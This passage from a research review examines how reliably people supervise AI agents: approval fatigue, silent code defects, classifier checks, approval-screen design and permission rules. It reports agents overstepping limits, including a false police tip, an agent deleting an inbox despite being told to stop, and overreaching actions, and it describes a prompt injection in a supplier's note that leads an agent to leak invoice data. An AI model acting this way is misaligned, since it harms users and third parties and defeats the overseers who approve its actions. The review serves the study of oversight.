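The evidence is strongest for expertise. In the mammogram experiment, when the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating 46% of the time, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. If each wrong rating did harm, using very experienced radiologists instead of inexperienced ones would cut the share of errors that get through from 80% to 54%, or by about a third. Based on one small trial, the case-by-case rating from other models may add as much as 15 points on flawed cases. Step-by-step explanations made no visible difference to how often radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses. Supervisors who experience failures in training check more, but the effect on the share of errors they catch is uncertain. Studies of practice have measured how well doctors work unaided, not how many of an AI's errors they catch.

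No study here tested supervisors on a true novelty. Dratsch and colleagues planted their errors, as did the researchers in both ChatGPT trials. In the experiments by Spitzer and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues, the models made their own mistakes, but the questions were established and had known answers. Chanda and colleagues also tested their model on case reports published after its training, but did not give those cases to the physicians.

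Most of these aids also work only if someone or something has already detected the problem. Trainers have to know about a failure before they can teach people about it, and a warning light stays green if every model behind it misses the change. Expertise in the task doesn't have this limitation, because a radiologist can recognise a tumour without knowing why the AI overlooked it. That makes expertise the most promising defence against unforeseen errors, though its benefit against them is still an assumption.

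## How well do people supervise AI agents?

People supervise AI agents poorly when they have to approve one small action after another. They seem to do better when they judge a whole plan, or when something has visibly gone wrong. In the largest experiment described here, paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command about six times in seven. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are common and researchers can check whether the finished code works.

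The doctors in the diagnosis experiments usually compared one answer with one case. An agent may take hundreds of actions, some of them irreversible. Its supervisor is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and has to judge the agent's actions along the way.

### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they keep coding agents under control.

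| Form | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Write standing instructions and list things the agent must never do | They know little about how the agent works, and some feel they have little control over it |
| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, sometimes write the key piece of code themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
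| Watching live | Glance at the agent's log, or stop a run that is taking unusually long | The agent's account of its reasoning can be wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes and run tests | They didn't write the code, and each fix may change other parts, so they have to review it all again |

Developers rarely watched their agents live, although people usually imagine a human on the loop doing this. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small, quick tasks that they could check at the end. That reason for not watching becomes weaker as people leave agents running for hours.

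The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, which they did in very different ways. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly what the code did. Others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Many took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd.

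The developers also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Supervision may therefore be least effective where the supervisor knows least about the subject. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

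The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. Interviews also can't show how many errors these methods catch.

### Approving one step at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. After many harmless requests, people may start to approve new ones out of habit, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

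A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.)

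The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, blocked 89% of the same commands. Readers can calculate how often the two agreed from the published totals.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
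| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed if their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes, but they blocked six. Using both would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, as with the face recognition errors that remain at strict settings.

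Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in sessions, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is a natural explanation for this drop, which resembles the vigilance decrement. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have approved them more quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

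The 13.6% may not apply directly to ordinary work. The testers were in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automatic check, and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default. Still, people doing real work would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to block a dangerous command to match the automatic check.

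Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't say exactly how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the share of all prompts that users refuse in ordinary work, their sensitivity (*d′*) was only about 0.8. In an earlier test, the automatic check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it did not reach 89% by blocking everything.

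In that earlier test, the automatic check also missed 17% of 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In those misses, the check usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes. The large experiment suggests that few people review that carefully.

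Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their projects were.

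By June 2026, many users of Claude Code's command-line version had stopped reviewing commands one by one. Nearly half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Skipping review may be a reasonable response to the workload. Someone who gets 200 prompts a day would spend more than half an hour reviewing them at ten seconds each, and nearly all of the commands would be harmless.

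### Why people reject plans but not commands

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. They are clearly willing to disagree with the agent. They can judge a plan against their own aims, and they see it before the agent has done the work, so it is easy to change. The agent asks permission to run a command in the middle of the work, and the command's danger may depend on a detail such as which folder it deletes.

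The two figures measure different skills, though. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people find the dangerous steps in plans. A plan also omits most of what the agent will do. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of work into planning, then often assumed that the agent had kept to the plan. They could therefore miss a change of approach if the agent met something unexpected.

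### Checking finished work

A programmer reviewing finished code can run and test it, and so has more evidence than someone reading a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code that visibly failed a set of supplied checks for another, and defective code that passed the checks (a silent failure) for the third. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

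Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no visible difference.

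In one task, the agent had to write code that totalled a member's charges and subtracted any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Step reached | Tasks |
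|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check.)

Nearly all participants checked something, but many checks could not have exposed the defect. Some people ran the same example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant. In the second round, participants chose better checks and understood the results better, though they checked no more often than in the first.

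People who missed a defect were usually confident that there wasn't one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so an organisation can't find its weak supervisors by asking how sure they are. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went on repairs after they had found the problem.

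A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, a single success can restore people's trust, and they will have few reminders to check an agent that rarely fails visibly.

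These participants had more reason for suspicion than most supervisors, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. But some said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

### The right answer by the wrong method

An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

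By chance, that fly moved at about average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The team found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. With another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result with no visible sign of the error.

A second problem was even harder to see. To label when a fly's leg is on the ground, an agent may have to move data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If it overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, checks such work by plotting the left and right legs together, since they should alternate when a fly walks. This catches serious mistakes quickly, but the legs still appear to alternate when every label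 is off by one frame.

Ryo's check depends on knowing how flies walk, the kind of expertise that helped radiologists reject wrong advice. The alternative, reading everything the agents do, soon becomes impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at four words a second would take a supervisor half an hour.

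This fieldwork shows how an agent's mistakes can escape review, but it can't show how often they do. The laboratory was also looking for such mistakes, unlike most users of agents.

### Watching an agent use the web

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether people could protect an agent from manipulative web pages. These might add an item to the shopping basket, or tick a box in advance that lets the company share the customer's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. When supervising, they watched recordings of Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, and could let it continue or reject its actions.

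Compared with people working alone, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, apparently including the four ties.) Much of this improvement came from the agent itself. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask its user in the other five.

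Those five tasks, in which the agent tended to stop and ask, are the best test of what the supervisor added. Supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Only about ten people did each version of a task, so the results for individual tasks are unreliable.

Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One "did not even see" the other products on a page. Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions.

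They did better partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This can prevent harm even if the supervisor hasn't identified the trick. In everyday use, stopping the agent this way would also interrupt a lot of harmless work, and people might soon stop doing it. A recording is also easier to pause than a live agent, and Operator is now outdated. But supervisors' attention may well narrow with better agents too, because the narrowing comes from following someone else's choices.

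### Two incidents in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police criticised the delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

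Submitting a form is an ordinary action for a web agent, so it may not set off an alarm. A supervisor who reviewed the agent's work afterwards could work out what happened but could not stop a tip that had already reached the police.

Human review worked in another case the same month. A maintainer of a public software project refused malicious code from an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer was judging a stranger's contribution and had no task waiting on it, so refusing was probably easier than it is for a user who wants their own agent to finish. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. We also can't infer from one refusal how often other maintainers would have approved the code.

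### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. They add to Bainbridge's point about lost practice by arguing that prolonged use also weakens people's attention and critical thinking.

The evidence supports parts of this claim. People take shortcuts when they review an agent's work, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But taking shortcuts doesn't mean that someone's ability has declined, and a drop within one session may disappear after a rest. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but those people did not have to catch an agent's mistakes.

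A lasting decline is therefore still an inference. The colonoscopy studies came closest to testing it, but their results conflicted, and they measured only unaided work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents did no worse than others at fixing silent defects, and participants improved after seeing their results. The experiment had only 36 participants and one session, so it is weak evidence against a decline, but it does suggest that practice with feedback can help.

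Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a "potential" feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward agents for reassuring people instead of doing the work correctly. Supervisors would then find errors even harder to notice. Some evidence supports separate parts of the loop, such as research showing that users prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurement of the whole loop in a working agent.

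Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This is a good argument that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that supervisors get worse over time. Samir Passi is an author of this paper, the developer interview study and the laboratory fieldwork study, so their support for the same view is not fully independent.

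Researchers could test directly whether long supervision erodes people's ability to catch errors by planting errors in the work that the same supervisors review over many months, then comparing them with colleagues who still do the task by hand. They would also need to test people after a rest, to separate a lasting loss of ability from fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, though, most of the problem was there from the start, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, before long supervision could have worn them down.

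## Which arrangements make supervision more reliable?

Supervision becomes more reliable when supervisors receive the evidence for a decision already assembled, and when the system can safely wait for an answer. Attempts to keep people alert have had mixed results. Planted test errors mainly help people catch more errors of the same kind, so they do little to help with unexpected ones. Machine-enforced limits can contain failures nobody foresaw, but researchers have tested them much less.

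### Planting errors for the supervisor to find

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use software that adds stored X-ray pictures of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats appear more often in the images and gives screeners regular feedback. The software also gives the airport a hit rate for each screener. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

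Screeners at the airport in this study found 88% of the planted weapons. They may find fewer real ones, because some of the planted pictures look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag.

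In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets in the laboratory, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding bursts of trials with many targets and feedback helped. It also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted trials with feedback helped people find a rare letter T among Ls. When there were two rare targets, T and O, people improved more on whichever the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted trials drew people's eyes towards the features of the target they had practised on. People did not inspect more of the display. A supervisor trained this way would probably get better at finding the planted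 kinds of error, but not much better at finding new kinds.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents. A supervisor who missed one would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Measuring how well one supervisor catches errors is also slow. If a supervisor notices about 60% of planted errors, it takes about 92 of them to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. At one planted error a day, that is more than four months of work, and the developer may update the agent more than once in that time.

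A second reader may be a better use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that double reading reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task published by Kunar and colleagues in 2021. Double reading doesn't require anyone to predict the error, but it doubles the labour. It also fails if both people wait for the same machine to alert them, as the pairs of students in the flight simulations seem to have done.

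### Keeping people alert

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a similar idea over three half-hour sessions, using the same tasks as the 1993 flight simulation. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automatic routine for ten minutes. Another group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and the control groups never did.

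Everyone caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could get the task back caught significantly more. The experiment followed them for only another 40 minutes, so it can't show how often a supervisor would need to repeat the manual work. The supervisor must also still be able to do the task by hand, and the work slows down while they do it. For example, a programmer could write one feature a week unaided, but could not take over from an agent at the agent's speed.

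The evidence that shorter shifts prevent fading attention is weaker than the rules suggest. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research institute for airport security, describes a study in which busy screeners found fewer planted weapons after ten minutes, though the initial drop was only 2%. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed screeners at work for four months. Some inspected images for up to an hour, and CASRA (2023) concluded that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if people could stop early when their concentration faded.

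The effect of long sessions seems to vary by job. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (2022) describes the research on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) found that mammogram readers mostly improved over a session. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader is finished, while a radar signal disappears. Short shifts therefore probably matter more for someone watching a moving car than for someone reviewing an agent's finished code.

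Breaks also cost money and disrupt continuity. With 20 minutes on and 10 off, an employer needs three people for every two posts, unless they do other useful work in between. Whoever takes over also has to learn what has been happening. That takes little time for a screener, who starts afresh with every bag, but it could take a plant operator half an hour.

Many cars that steer themselves have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head and triggers a warning when the driver looks away for too long. Such a camera could have interrupted the Uber safety driver's 26.5-second glance before the Tempe crash. It would have helped less with the last glance, which began a little under six seconds before impact. A warning after three seconds would have come almost three seconds before impact. To stop in time, the car had to start braking at least 1.1 seconds before it would have reached the woman,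 so the driver would have had less than two seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake.

A camera also can't show whether a driver understands what is ahead. In medicine, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) cites research in which more than a third of missed cancers were in places the radiologist had never looked at. So in up to two thirds of the misses, the radiologist may have looked at the cancer without recognising it. The 2017 study found that showing people where they had looked did not improve their searches. If a car responds to a driver's wandering gaze by switching off the automation, as in the simulator study by Merat and colleagues, it hands control to someone who isn't ready for it. A warning, followed if necessary by a controlled stop, would avoid that.

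### Assembling the evidence

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still approve something harmful, because the evidence of harm may not be in the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

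In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four approval screens. The most elaborate screen quoted the user's original restriction and summarized the combined effect in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It linked the statement to the events behind it and left the verdict to the reviewer.

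| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

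People became a little more cautious as the screens improved, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Their sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.3 with the simplest screen to 1.8 with the most elaborate one.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the effect of organising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the true effect could range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

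Half of the requests were unsafe, so these reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. In ordinary work nearly all requests are harmless, and a better screen may help less if the reviewer has stopped reading. A reviewer with 200 requests a day would also spend nearly two hours on the consequence screen and, at the same refusal rate, reject about 28 harmless ones. The statements on the screen were also always correct. Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they recommend testing this next.

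### When nobody has defined an error

A better interface can't help supervisors much if they don't know what counts as a mistake. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors at a German university. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on its behaviour.

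The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments had any effect. After about two months, the researchers added several features to the interface. Tutors liked being able to filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other. The researchers also changed the assistant once in response to the feedback, but the tutors still had doubts about whether their comments had any effect.

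More seriously, the tutors had no common standard. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one chat and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can settle this, because the people in charge have to decide how the assistant should behave. The study covered one small group and did not measure how many mistakes the tutors caught, but it suggests that an organisation should define what counts as an error before it blames supervisors for missing one.

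### Testing whether people understand the work

Supervisors may also approve work that none of them understands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human code review comments in public AI projects became less frequent between early 2024 and June 2026. The number of comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments don't prove that people understand less.

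Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people would have to explain the design, code and results without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until they could. Repeated failures would force it to withdraw releases already in use.

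A company would not have to audit everything. If staff fail to understand a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one case is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

When staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they don't understand, but it takes 90 audits to have the same chance when the share is 5%.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. Staff could cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access may be reluctant to fail anyone. The proposal also exempts staff from explaining why an AI model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can fully explain this. The audits could therefore help people find mistakes in AI-written code, but would help much less when a learned system fails in an unfamiliar situation.

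### Fewer requests, and rules written beforehand

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests that people use their judgement better on a few large decisions. A developer can group an agent's related actions so that users review them together, or let users write rules in advance. In principle, a rule such as "never delete anything" protects users even when they are tired or distracted.

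*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested permission rules set by users with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked about every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

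| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask about | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. Both actions that read private data were overreaching, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Stricter rules for other actions would also have blocked some necessary ones. The few "never"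 rules people wrote blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 that the task required.

Users sometimes want an action that goes beyond their original request. When the assistant asked people in the rules group whether it could phone the airport to confirm the flight, everyone it asked agreed, and a user can reasonably extend a task when asked. But they also contradicted themselves, approving 24 of the 56 requests to do something overreaching that they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

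After Yan corrected for testing several differences, the difference from the model-based system could have been due to chance, but the difference from approving everything remained statistically significant. The experiment was also a simulation with nothing real at stake. In real use, software would have to work out which rule applies to each action. When Yan gave a language model that task, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

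Narrower rules might work better, such as letting the system message one colleague but requiring it to ask before messaging anyone new. But someone still has to think of each category beforehand. The four categories in the experiment did not cover changing a calendar entry, for example, so the system changed one without asking.

### Giving the supervisor time

A system with a safe fallback state can reach a harmless condition by itself and stay there, as when a car pulls off the road and stops. The supervisor then has minutes instead of seconds to work out what is wrong. This also works for unforeseen problems, provided the system detects that something is wrong.

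Some systems have no state in which they can safely stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and an AI agent that halts while moving a customer database may leave records missing from both the old copy and the new one. The agent's designers would have to build in points where it can stop safely. A state that is safe for one machine can also cause trouble when many enter it at once, as happened when Waymo's cars waited during the San Francisco power cut.

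Making actions reversible gives the supervisor time to correct a mistake. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If the mail system lets the agent move messages to a bin but not permanently delete them, she can recover them even if the agent ignores her instructions.

A delay serves a similar purpose for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose a supervisor reviews an agent's outgoing payments once an hour. If the system holds each payment for ten minutes, the supervisor will see only about one in six before it leaves, but an hour's hold would let them see every payment. The delay has to match how often the supervisor checks, and it only helps if someone does check. A one-hour hold would probably not have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic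 reported 81 days later.

Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This saves a lot of clicking, but it also treats silence as approval. For an irreversible action, waiting for the user's answer would be safer.

### Limits that people set and machines enforce

A machine can enforce a limit faster than any person could react. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a car that always stays far enough back to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible. Engineers can prove that cars following such rules won't collide, whatever software chooses their routes and speeds. But the proof requires full knowledge of how the system and its surroundings behave. Financial markets use a cruder limit called a circuit breaker, which caps how far a price can move. It requires no model of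 the market but gives a much weaker guarantee.

Manheim proposes a compromise called the dynamic safety envelope. The machine enforces limits at its own speed, while people adjust those limits more slowly. Software looks for unusual changes and alerts people when a limit may need review.

As an invented example, suppose every delivery vehicle in a fleet must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking and *d* the visible distance, the rule is

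*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

Each vehicle measures *d* continuously and never exceeds the resulting speed. A person in the control room sets *a* for the whole fleet, using weather reports. With a reaction time of half a second, the limits are:

| Conditions | Braking set by the person | Visible distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 6 m/s² | 60 metres | 54 mph |
| Wet and clear | 3 m/s² | 60 metres | 39 mph |
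| Wet with thick fog | 3 m/s² | 15 metres | 18 mph |

The person makes one decision when rain is forecast, and the vehicles apply it thousands of times a minute. But if the rain arrives before the person changes the setting, the envelope is wrong. A vehicle travelling at 54 mph on the wet road would need 108 metres to stop, and would reach an obstacle 60 metres away at 38 mph.

An envelope limits a quantity such as a vehicle's speed, so nobody has to foresee why the software might fail. The vehicle stays within the limit whether the software has mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow or met something new. But someone has to choose the right quantity to limit, since a speed limit won't keep a vehicle out of a closed lane. Manheim knew of no working system of this kind in 2018 and offered no test of the idea.

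### Letting a machine check first

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers blocked only 13.6%, so it makes sense to have software screen every action and let people judge a few. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models as agents. Adding an automatic check reduced the number of runs with malicious instructions that ended in an unauthorised action from 110 to 13 out of 240. It also reduced how many harmless tasks the agents completed, from 214 to 206 out of 240.

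Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. An automatic check flags 89% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the rest, the rates Anthropic reported from two separate tests. A person then has to review about 409 actions instead of 100,000, which at 33 seconds each takes less than four hours instead of more than 900. About one in 46 flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 among all actions.

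The check stops 89% of the harmful actions if it blocks everything it flags, but it may stop far fewer if a person makes the final decision. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions for every participant, and people approved 46% of them. At that rate, the check and the person together would stop only 48% of the harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the machine block clear violations and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

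The person can't correct what the check fails to flag. If the check uses a model similar to the agent's, both may misread the same unfamiliar situation, and the action will go through unseen. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by having their check use a record of what the agent did and ignore the agent's own account. This check caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, but only 64% when parts were missing. It also compares actions with restrictions written by the user, so it can't detect a harm that the user didn't think to forbid.

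Reviewing a random sample of the actions that passed could reveal such a blind spot, though slowly. In the example, about one harmful action gets past the check, and a sample of 1,000 passed actions has only about a 1% chance of including it. If a novelty made these misses a hundred times more common, the chance of including at least one would rise to two in three, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

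## What do the rules on human oversight demand, and can a person meet them?

Most rules on human oversight require that a person be able to supervise a system, but they don't require evidence that the person succeeds. Some requirements, such as a working stop button, are easy to test, but others, such as staying aware of one's own bias, describe a state of mind that may not prevent any errors. For self-driving cars, the United Kingdom instead plans to authorise only those that nobody needs to watch.

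### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. It mainly binds the provider (the company that develops the system), which must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The provider can build in safeguards, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

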